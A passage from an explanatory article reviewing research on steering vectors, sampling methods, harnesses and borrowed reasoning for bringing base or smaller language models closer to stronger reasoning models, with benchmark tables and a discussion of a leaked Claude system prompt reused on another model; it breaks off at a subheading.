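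A revised version of the paper (2026) changes the training by fitting the vectors at positions where the base model's most probable token differs from the thinking model's. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the steering strength based on the base model's activations. One example problem in this version is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, settled on a wrong answer. The hybrid made an estimate, checked it, judged it too low and tried particular values until it reached the correct answer, 17.

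### How much of the gap the hybrid closed

The first version of the paper became known for its recovered share of "up to 91%". It tested five pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH500. DeepSeek had distilled four of the thinking models, training them to imitate R1's written reasoning. The fifth was QwQ-32B, from the developer of Qwen.

| Base model | Thinking model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Recovered share |
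|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | GSM8K | 83.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | MATH500 | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | GSM8K | 37.8 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | MATH500 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | GSM8K | 90.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | MATH500 | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% |
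| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | GSM8K | 92.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | MATH500 | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

The GSM8K shares for the larger models mean little because their base versions already score above 90%. The 82% is a gain of 1.8 points on a gap of 2.2, or 9 questions out of 11 if the test had 500 questions, which seems likely from the scores. In the smallest pair, the thinking model did worse than the base model, so there was no gap to recover.

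On MATH500 the gaps are wide enough to interpret. The two thinking models paired with Qwen2.5-32B scored almost the same, yet the hybrid recovered 57% of the gap to the distilled model and 91% of the gap to QwQ. Noise or different settings may explain some of this difference, since the same base model scored 59.4 in one comparison and 63.4 in the other.

The revised version covers nine pairs. Hybrids for distilled models recovered only about a tenth of the gap on average, far less than most of the first version's figures for them, while those for models trained by reinforcement learning recovered much more. The first version described QwQ, the model in the pair behind the headline result, as trained directly by reinforcement learning, but the revised version lists it as trained by a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. The cleaner evidence on reinforcement learning now comes from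 four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, whose developers applied it to base Qwen models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

The contrast probably arises because reinforcement learning keeps a model's reasoning close to what its base model would write. The model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly strengthens reasoning it already sometimes produces. A distilled model learns from a larger teacher, whose reasoning may include steps that the smaller base model would almost never take. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found support for this. Answers from a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning were among those its base model was most likely to give, although they checked this on only two problems. A distilled model, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had.

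The steering statistics in the revised paper by Venhoff and colleagues fit the same explanation. On MATH500, the hybrids with distilled thinking models steered 12% to 23% of tokens, whereas those with Open-Reasoner-Zero models steered 5% to 12%. The hybrids with distilled models closed less of the gap despite steering more tokens.

A good prompt might also have closed part of the gap. In the revised experiments, the base model and the hybrid receive only a short request to answer the question, while the thinking models are also told to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base model's prompt minimal so that any reasoning would come from the vectors and not from the instructions. This makes sense for studying the vectors, but it may lower the base model's score.

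Results varied between training runs, so the revised version uses the best of three sets of vectors for each pair, chosen by how much each set recovered on 788 questions. The selection was fair because these questions did not overlap with the final tests. But all the tests were in mathematics, so the results don't show whether the vectors would help with programming or scientific reasoning.

### What the thinking model contributes

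Venhoff and colleagues tested the hybrid's components on the pair that had reached 91% in the first version.

| Version of the hybrid | MATH500 score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| General vector only | 76.8 | 58% |
| General vector plus random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2 | 60% |
| General vector plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8 | 63% |
| Complete hybrid | 84.4 | 91% |

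Nearly two thirds of the hybrid's gain came from the general vector, which has nothing to do with choosing the right skill at the right time. Well-chosen category vectors added another 7.6 points, about a third of the gap between the base model and the thinking model. The headline figure therefore overstates the evidence that training teaches a model when to use each skill.

The thinking model chose which reasoning steps to take, so it had to process the text throughout. Anyone who can run both models could use the thinking model alone, so the hybrid is useful as an experiment rather than as a substitute. It tests whether a base model can carry out a reasoning step when steered to do so.

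The thinking model might also pass on more than timing. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the base model must be doing the reasoning, because 15 vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true of the vectors, but the sequence of choices among them differs for every problem. On MATH500 this hybrid steered about 98 tokens per problem. Each choice among 15 categories can carry almost 4 bits, so the choices could convey up to about 380 bits about a single problem, easily enough to favour one method or number over another. The thinking model's preference among the candidate tokens is another way to pass on such information.

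We can't tell from the experiment whether the hybrid works this way, because choosing categories at random would lower the score whether or not it does. A stricter test would use a small classifier to choose the categories from the base model's activations alone. If the hybrid still recovered most of the gap, the claim that base models can reason would be much stronger.

### A vector that works in only one sibling

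Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, got a less encouraging result for base models. They studied only backtracking, and only in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and its distilled version.

The distilled model wrote out its reasoning on 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where the distilled model backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same text through both the base and distilled models and extracted a vector from each by contrasting the text just before backtracking with the reasoning as a whole. The best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence, so they reflect something that leads up to backtracking rather than the words that express it.

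Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model at layer 10 made words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more frequent. It worked about as well as the distilled model's own vector, and the two vectors pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.74, where 1 means identical directions). Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that training connected this representation to a new behaviour. The base model's vector does not directly favour the word "wait", so it doesn't work by just inserting that word. The vector is also only part of the mechanism, since the same direction appears at many points where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it.

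This appears to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues' claim that base models can carry out the reasoning behaviours of thinking models, which include backtracking. The disagreement could come from how the vectors were made. Ward and colleagues used extracted vectors, which capture how a model represents a situation. An optimiser instead searches for a direction that changes the base model's output, which may be a different direction. A trained vector might therefore produce backtracking where an extracted one does not.

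The hybrid's results also provide little evidence about backtracking in this pair. In the revised version, the Llama hybrid's most-used categories were restating the question and doing arithmetic, which a base model would probably do anyway. On MATH500, where changing approach should matter more than on school problems, the first version recovered only 3.5% of the Llama gap.

Base models may also differ in whether they can backtrack unaided. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 answers to the hardest problems of AIME 2024 and found that a base model's correct answers tended to be long and to include reflection on earlier steps. If that model can already backtrack, a vector would have an existing ability to strengthen, which Llama may lack. The missing experiment is to train a backtracking vector on the Llama base model and check whether the model then tries another approach or only writes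 "wait".

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Both experiments depend on text written by a thinking model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, avoided this by training steering vectors directly with reinforcement learning. Each vector starts as a list of zeros, and training adjusts it to make successful attempts at mathematics problems more likely. The same vector then acts on every token, without a thinking model deciding when to apply it.

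Full fine-tuning with the same kind of reward gives a direct comparison. Sinii and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already received ordinary post-training. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. "Sampling" means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The single vectors are at layer 16 for Qwen and layer 9 for Llama.

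| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Unmodified, always the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at one layer, sampling | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers, sampling | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, sampling | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Measured against the unmodified model under sampling, one steering vector recovers 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning for Qwen and 88% for Llama. Vectors at every layer recover 97% and 96%. But the unmodified models improve by about 10 points if they always take the most probable token. Measured from that higher baseline, the single vector recovers 81% of the gain for Qwen and 65% for Llama. So under sampling, both vectors and fine-tuning get part of their gain from making the model less random, which a user can do by changing a setting.

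Even so, adding a few thousand numbers at one layer produced most of the improvement that came from training billions of weights. So few numbers can't contain much new mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the necessary ability. The result also casts doubt on the idea that a base model needs an external mechanism to select when to use each skill. Adding the same numbers every time was enough in these tests, presumably because the rest of the network determines their effect in each context.

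Some of the improvement was simple, as the vector at Qwen's last layer shows. It raised the score to 29.4, achieving about half of the gain from full fine-tuning. No later layer processes its effect, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Its strongest effect was to make the answer begin with "To", as in "To solve this problem". When Sinii and colleagues added that word to the unmodified model's prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, around three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama, the favoured opening was "Step", which also helped, though less.

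Vectors at earlier layers affected more than the first word. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer made the model favour words about the process, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". It also made line breaks and Python comment signs more likely, both of which often come before a passage of mathematics. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this makes the model less likely to finish too soon. They could not trace the effect of the middle-layer vectors, which worked best, to a single part of the network.

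Unlike extracted vectors, these vectors had to be trained, which required many sampled attempts and an automatic checker. The fine-tuned models were also modest reasoners. The fully trained Qwen solved 13.3% of AIME 2025, and its answers had to fit within about 4,000 tokens. Matching such models is easier than matching a thinking model that has learned to reason at much greater length.

#### Transfer between related models

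A vector trained on one model can help another with the same number of layers and of activations per layer. Sinii and colleagues swapped complete sets of vectors between base, instruction-trained and mathematical versions of the same model. The table shows the benefit a model got from another version's vectors as a percentage of the benefit it got from its own. A negative value means the other version's vectors did harm.

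| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base to Instruct | 94% | 55% | 74% |
| From Instruct to base | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| From base to Math | 36% | 32% | – |
| From Math to base | 32% | 74% | – |
| From Instruct to Math | 21% | 5% | – |
| From Math to Instruct | 31% | −34% | – |

Vectors from a base model worked fairly well in its Instruct version, where they had 55% to 94% of the effect of the Instruct model's own vectors. In the base model, Instruct vectors had only 28% to 38% of the effect of the base model's own. One possible reason is that the Instruct models already do some of what a base model's vectors must add, so their own vectors leave it out. Transfers involving the math versions were less predictable. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 74% of the effect of the base model's own vectors in the base model, but they made the Instruct model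 worse. Vectors that improve reasoning are therefore partly specific to the model they were trained on, even within one family.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or select it?

These experiments bear on a dispute about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method behind most thinking models. Researchers disagree about whether it only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, or can also teach reasoning the base model doesn't have. A prompt or vector has a much better chance of replacing training if the reasoning is already there.

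Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If reinforcement learning creates new ability, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both have hundreds of attempts.

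With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than their base models on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Even two trained models that led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt fell behind when given enough attempts.

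On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Training raised the success rate on most of these problems, but the trained model never solved some that the base model solved occasionally. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the proportion solved within 256 attempts fell.

A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also considered whether the trained models did worse only because their answers were less varied. Making the trained models' output as random as the base models' helped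 slightly but did not close the gap.

The results support the selection view for the models and training runs in the study. Someone who wants one answer would still need a way to check 256 answers to find the correct one, so the results don't make the base model the better choice for that person. The programming experiments started from instruction-trained or distilled models, so only the mathematical comparisons isolate the difference from a base model.

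#### Better sampling from the base model

If correct reasoning is present in a base model but rare, a better way of choosing among its possible answers might bring it out. Karan and Du propose one in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which needs neither training nor a checker. Their method samples from the "power distribution", which takes the probability that the base model gives to each complete answer and raises it to a power α:

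p_α(answer) ∝ p(answer)^α

With α set to 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, has a different effect because it acts on each token without regard to what could follow.

Suppose an answer can start with A or B. A has a probability of 40% and only one possible continuation. B has a probability of 60% and six equally likely continuations, so each complete answer starting with B has a probability of 10%. Raising the probabilities of the first tokens to the fourth power reduces A's share to about 16%. Doing the same to complete answers raises it to about 98%. The power distribution therefore gives more weight to openings that lead to one highly probable answer, even if another opening is more probable initially.

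Computing this exactly is impossible because there are too many possible answers. Instead, the algorithm writes an answer in blocks, repeatedly picks an earlier position, rewrites the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability of the whole answer. Karan and Du report that a single answer chosen this way is about as good as one from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

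A later paper, *Power-SMC* (2026), replaces the repeated rewriting with a method that develops many answers in parallel, and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. It also found that the base model kept improving with more samples while models trained by reinforcement learning stopped, which agrees with the results of Yue and colleagues.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, sped up the method by concentrating on the tokens where the base model is uncertain. They found that the power distribution differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few clusters of tokens where the model has several plausible ways to continue. Their version scored 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original algorithm. The hybrid of Venhoff and colleagues also improved results by changing a small part of the text, so in both cases a base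 model that went wrong often needed correction at only a few points.

The sampling method does not always help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of AIME problems and reported the following percentages of correct answers.

| Problems | Most probable token | Ordinary sampling | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 |
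| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

On AIME 2025 the method only matched always taking the most probable token, and on the older problems it did slightly worse. It also raised the proportion of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the proportion that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. A variant that intervened only at selected positions reduced the proportion of problems solved within 16 attempts from 30% to about 24%.

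These failures suggest a limit on what better selection can do. The method relies on a base model's most probable complete answers also being its best. This may often be true on moderately difficult problems, but on harder ones the most probable answer may be wrong or repetitive, and favouring it makes the error more likely. So even when a base model can produce correct reasoning, as Yue and colleagues found, selecting that reasoning by probability alone can be difficult.

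#### Longer training and help from a teacher

The experiments by Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model solve problems its base model can't. ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argued that it would. According to ProRL, earlier training runs were too short and covered too narrow a range of tasks, and longer training on varied tasks let a small model solve problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. If so, the results of Yue and colleagues reflect how reinforcement learning was done in early 2025 more than the limits of the method itself.

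*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a more recent example of training that goes beyond the base model. The method first samples many answers to find problems at or just past the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new reasoning more reliable. Models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families improved whether they had one attempt or 256.

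The gain at 256 attempts is the kind that Yue and colleagues failed to find, but it is difficult to credit to reinforcement learning because a teacher guided the model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation lets a model solve new problems, and a teacher's guidance could have the same effect. The curriculum result is therefore compatible with the view that new reasoning must come from outside the model, while ProRL's claim directly challenges that view. If that claim is correct, a vector that recovers the gains from a short run of reinforcement learning may still miss some of what the model would learn from a longer run.

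## Can a smaller model be brought up to a larger one?

The base-model experiments mostly compared models of the same size. When the more capable model is also larger, some of its advantage comes from knowledge and computing capacity that the smaller model lacks. But part of the advantage may come from things the smaller model can be given, such as a better method, stricter formatting or software that does some of the work.

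### A leaked prompt on a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a new tier above its Opus models, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. During the suspension, some users tried to recreate Fable 5 by giving its system prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between these two is due to size.

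Claude Fable 5's system prompt had leaked onto GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, 2026) describes a 3,826-line file that steers the model in the Claude app, with rules about safety, tone and restraint. BestHub's *Can You Revive Claude Fable 5 in Four Simple Steps?* summarises a tutorial for using it. The steps were to download the file, put it in the project folder, start Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) with the file as its system prompt, and switch to "Opus 4.8 Max". In the tutorial's example, an Apple-style landing page made this way closely resembled Fable 5's own style in layout, formatting and wording. Another user reported a similar likeness.

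A Japanese user objected that the file is mostly dialogue templates, tool specifications and rules for using skills, so it is a "skin" that can't improve the underlying model. The tutorial's author later said it was all a joke.

BestHub's *Reproducing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and a Prompt* makes a larger claim. Its title claims 90% of Fable 5's performance on consumer graphics cards. Opus 4.8 can't run on those cards because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. The 90% figure could be true even if the prompt did nothing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, R&D World gives Opus 4.8 a score of 82.7 and Claude Mythos 5 a score of 88.0. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, so its score is the better measure of the underlying model. Opus 4.8 reaches 94% of that score without any borrowed prompt, even though its recovered share is then zero.

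Extra checking is one of several other factors that could make the borrowed prompt look more effective than it was. The article with the 90% title also covers a passage that makes the model verify each claim before it reports progress, and a file in which the model keeps notes on what it has learned. Both may well help Opus 4.8, but they might help Fable 5 too, so a fair comparison would give them to both models.

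Anyone who compared the result with their usual Opus 4.8 may also have changed the reasoning effort along with the prompt, because "Max" appears to refer to Claude's highest effort setting and the default is "high". Equal effort settings would not guarantee a fair test either. According to Anthropic's guide to Fable 5, as quoted by the blogger desty, the model at lower effort often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", the second-highest setting.

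The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, also affects benchmark scores. According to R&D World, Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic tested it with a different harness. Someone who compared the old score with Mythos 5's 88.0 would conclude that the new harness had closed 60% of the gap between the models.

Hand-picked examples are the weakest evidence, because the two models are often close. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 vs Claude Opus 4.8*, a page from a company that sells access to both, reports that Fable 5 leads by 42 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks scored by comparing pairs of answers. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 56% of comparisons. Opus 4.8 would therefore produce the preferred answer in 44% of cases with no help, so one attractive landing page can't show that a prompt has closed the gap. It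 would take about 270 comparisons to distinguish a 56% win rate from an even split with reasonable confidence.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test. A convincing one would run each model with each prompt, in the same harness and at the same effort, with graders who don't know which combination produced an answer. The recovered share would be Opus 4.8's improvement when given Fable 5's prompt, divided by the gap between the models with their own prompts. Running Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's prompt would show how much Fable 5 depends on its own instructions. If it did almost as well without them, they would be unlikely to explain its lead. The prompt is easy to remove, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a user who ran Fable 5 in Claude Code with a single full stop in its place.

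Some of the test's tasks should have answers that software can check, because a prompt that copies Fable 5's style could sway graders even if they don't know which model they are reading. The tasks should also include long projects. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* lists runs lasting several days and correct first attempts at complex problems among the improvements over Opus 4.8, and building a landing page tests neither. The test would also have to leave out requests that Fable 5's safeguards hand to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% rate of such handoffs on the ProgramBench benchmark, where the test would have compared Opus 4.8 with itself.

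### The same help for both models

Some smaller tests did run the two models under the same conditions. In *Claude Fable 5*, 3h4x (2026) gave both models ten short tasks, three times each, in Claude Code with the same minimal system prompt. The tasks included repairing a function, writing a database query and solving altered versions of well-known puzzles. A program checked every answer. Fable 5 got all 30 right and Opus 4.8 got 22.

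Four of Opus 4.8's eight failures contained a correct answer after a line of commentary, although the task had asked for the answer alone. When 3h4x removed the commentary, its score rose to 26, halving the gap. A substitute should be able to close this sort of difference. A longer prompt may not be the best way, though, since Opus 4.8 had already failed to follow a clear instruction. A few lines of code that discard the commentary would be more dependable.

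Three of the other four failures came from a single puzzle. In the familiar version, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. 3h4x changed the price of the bat to exactly one dollar, which makes the ball 10 cents. Opus 4.8 answered 5 cents all three times. The fourth failure was an arithmetic slip that it didn't repeat. So the evidence here for a difference in reasoning is one puzzle, and a prompt telling the model to watch for altered questions might have prevented those failures.

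Even the format failures may have depended on a setting that the test did not control for each request. Developers can explicitly turn off private reasoning in Opus 4.8 but not in Fable 5. Anthropic warns in its notes that Opus 4.8 may write more of its reasoning into the visible answer when private reasoning is off.

An aid can also widen the gap between models. Anthropic had models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, and let them keep notes in files. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, so Fable 5's lead grew. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the usefulness of notes depends on how well the model judges what to write down and when to consult it. The evidence comes from a single game and is Anthropic's report on its own models.

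The same launch post describes a case where a harness did not make up for a weaker model. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even when the software around them gave them extra tools. Fable 5 finished it using only images of the screen, without maps or navigation aids.

The Opus models did catch up with Fable 5 on many tasks, but through a new model, Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as better at those tasks and cheaper to run. The top tier has also advanced, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 as the company's most capable model on general release.

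### Harnesses written by stronger models

Unlike file memory, a harness can do part of the model's reasoning for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones, mainly GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4.

The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, which is reasoning about what others know, believe and want. BigToM has two-choice questions whose answers depend on whether a character saw something change. Hi-ToM covers nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is. MMToM-QA tests whether a model can infer someone's goals and beliefs from their actions around a home, and MuMA-ToM covers interactions between several people.

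The strong model, or builder, received code for calling the weak model and 195 of the 3,900 questions (5%) with their answers. It wrote a program to answer such questions, tested it on this sample, studied the errors and revised it, typically running the full sample about five times. A person then ran the finished program on all 3,900 questions. The program could contain anything, including prompts, checks and ordinary code that answered a question without calling the weak model.

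All 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini improved its average score. The score rose from 48.8% to 76.3% on average, and to 91.2% in the best run. For some of the builders, the table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over their runs, and the share of questions that their harnesses answered with code or fixed rules.

| Set-up | BigToM | Hi-ToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
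| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 50.3 | 56.9 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 48.8 |
| Harness by GPT-5.4-mini itself | 98.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 47.4 | 68.1 |
| Harness by Opus 4.7, highest effort | 97.0 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 87.6 | 85.6 |
| Harness by GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Share answered by code or rules | 94 | 51 | 44 | 36 | – |

GPT-5.4, the larger sibling, averaged 61.9% without a harness, so the best run gives a recovered share of 324%. Code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions in that run, so the score doesn't show that the small model became more capable than the large one. In another run, with a harness by Opus 4.7, code or fixed rules answered every question and scored 87.9%, with no contribution from GPT-5.4-mini. Across the 18 runs with a record of how each answer was reached, those that relied more on code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72).

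The weak model therefore received mostly a program from the strong one. The builder worked out how the questions were constructed and wrote this down once as code, which handled most of the cases. This is a good way to answer thousands of similar questions cheaply, but it gives little evidence about whether the weak model could match the strong one on unfamiliar work, where nobody knows the structure of the questions in advance.

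BigToM is the clearest case. Its developers generated the questions from templates, and many answers follow from whether the text says the character noticed the change. A score of 100% on BigToM therefore isn't evidence that GPT-5.4-mini is good at theory of mind. Finding such patterns does take skill from the builder, who has to discover them from a small sample, and for that reason Qian and colleagues don't regard it as cheating.

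The low starting scores may also exaggerate the gains. Guessing on MMToM-QA's two-choice questions would give 50%, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model that Qian and colleagues also tested, scored 98% on MuMA-ToM without help but only 49% on BigToM. Weak reasoning alone doesn't easily explain scores at or below chance. The simple prompt or the answer format probably also caused errors, for example when a question asked for the least likely option. Harnesses that handled such wording specially scored 9 points higher on average than those that didn't, while forcing the model to reason step by step changed scores by less than one point. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of each technique, because most harnesses combined several.

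GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1% with a harness it wrote itself, more than the larger GPT-5.4 scored without one. Harnesses written by Opus 4.7, a stronger model, raised GPT-5.4-mini's average to 71.1% at Opus's lowest effort setting and 85.6% at its highest. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5.4 a harness too.

Harnesses raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average from 76.1% to 87.1%, but almost all of the gain came from BigToM. On Hi-ToM, where the model had done well without a harness, its average fell from about 82% to 77%. The harness made Gemini 3.5 Flash worse in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never made GPT-5.4-mini worse. This suggests that instructions and rules that help a weak model can hinder a stronger one. In Slay the Spire, by contrast, the stronger model gained more. The difference is probably that a harness full of rules replaces the model's judgment, whereas a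 memory file depends on it.

The harnesses did worst on the reasoning that was hardest to turn into rules. The eight strongest harnesses' accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 99.9% on questions without nested beliefs to 70.0% on questions with beliefs nested four deep. A harness that human researchers designed for theory of mind did better overall, with 93.9%.

### Borrowed reasoning

A stronger model can also reason about each problem and let another model finish, instead of writing a program in advance. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PreciseCoder*, using models that repair faulty code. Models trained only to pass tests often rewrite lines that were already correct, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B to repair the fault while changing as little else as possible. They measured precision, roughly the percentage of edited lines that the repair needed.

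They then took the trained model's reasoning about each problem and put it into the reply of the original Qwen3.5-9B, as though that model had written it. The original model wrote the repair without any further reasoning. (It was the starting point for this training, not a base model in the strict sense, since it could already reason before answering.)

| Qwen3.5-9B | Repairs that pass the tests | Precision | Lines edited |
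|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with its own reasoning | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 |
| Original, with the trained model's reasoning | 58.3% | 58.4% | 6.5 |
| Trained | 64.6% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Recovered share | 73% | 60% | 67% |

Giving the original model the trained model's reasoning as text recovered most of the gain in pass rate, with no change to the original model's weights. But that reasoning quoted every faulty line in 71% of the problems, and in 46% it also contained the corrected line word for word. In those 46%, the original model may only have had to copy the answer into the program. Like the hybrid of Venhoff and colleagues, in which a thinking model guided a base model, this method needs the stronger model to process every problem.

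The trained model's reasoning also helped larger models. When Zhan and colleagues gave it to five of them, including Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models' precision rose by 4.6 to 12.4 points, but their pass rates changed by only −1.5 to +4.3 points. The content of the reasoning mattered: reasoning from the original 9-billion-weight model lowered the pass rate of Qwen3.6-27B by 7.4 points, while the trained model's reasoning raised it by 4.3 points, or by 2.8 on average over three training runs. A small model with special training can therefore be better than a larger one at one narrow skill. Zhan and colleagues only used reasoning from 9-billion-weight models, so their results don't show how well a small model would use the reasoning of a much larger one, which might contain steps that it can't follow.

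A plain prompt did surprisingly well on the related problem of getting models to leave correct code alone. Zhan and colleagues asked models to debug 1,512 bug-free programs and counted how often the models made no changes.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Standard prompt | Prompt to check for a bug first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.6% | 71.0% |
| Trained | 51.6% | 73.7% |

The second prompt asked the model to decide whether the code contained a bug and to return it unchanged if it didn't. This helped the original model more than the training had and left the two models less than 3 points apart. The standard prompt presumably implied that the code had a bug, so part of the apparent gap in ability was a reasonable response to a misleading request. However, the result covers only correct programs, and a model that more readily returns code unchanged might also miss real bugs.

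Instructions helped less when the programs did contain bugs. The standard prompt already asked for minimal edits, yet the original model changed an average of 13.7 lines to fix a single-line bug. A prompt could tell the model that it was acceptable to leave the code unchanged, but asking for a small fix did not enable it to find the bug.

### Moving a direction between models

A harness or a passage of reasoning gives the smaller model the stronger model's work as code or text. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer an ability as a steering vector instead. Under their Master Key Hypothesis, an ability corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and a fairly simple calculation can convert this direction for use in another model.

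The conversion is necessary because models of different sizes have activation lists of different lengths, and the positions in one list don't correspond to those in the other. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues moved between sibling models didn't need converting because those models had the same dimensions.

The method, called Unlock, first extracts a vector in the usual way, by contrasting a version of the source model that shows the ability with one that doesn't. These can be the same model given two different prompts, or a base model and its post-trained version.

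The next step is alignment. Unlock runs the same questions through the source and target models, both in the state without the ability, and records their activations. For each model, a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds a small number k of directions that account for most of the activations. Each question now has k coordinates in each model. Writing A for the table of source coordinates and B for the table of target coordinates, with one row per question, the method finds the k × k matrix W that makes

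‖AW − B‖²

as small as possible. W acts as a conversion table between the two models. To move the vector, the method works out its k coordinates in the source, converts them with W, and builds a new vector from the target's k directions:

v_target = V_T Wᵀ V_Sᵀ v_source

Here the columns of V_S and V_T are the chosen directions in the source and the target. Suppose k is 2 and, across the questions, the target's first coordinate is always twice the source's, while the second coordinates are equal. A source vector with coordinates (1, 3) then becomes (2, 3) in the target. The mapping discards any part of the vector outside the chosen source directions.

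Finally, Unlock matches layers by relative depth, so a vector from halfway through the source model is added halfway through the target. It adds a vector at every layer and rescales the result to the activation's original length. None of these steps trains a model or requires correct answers, but Balasubramanian and colleagues chose settings such as k and the steering strength by trying combinations on separate development questions, which presumably did require the answers.

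#### Compared with a reasoning prompt

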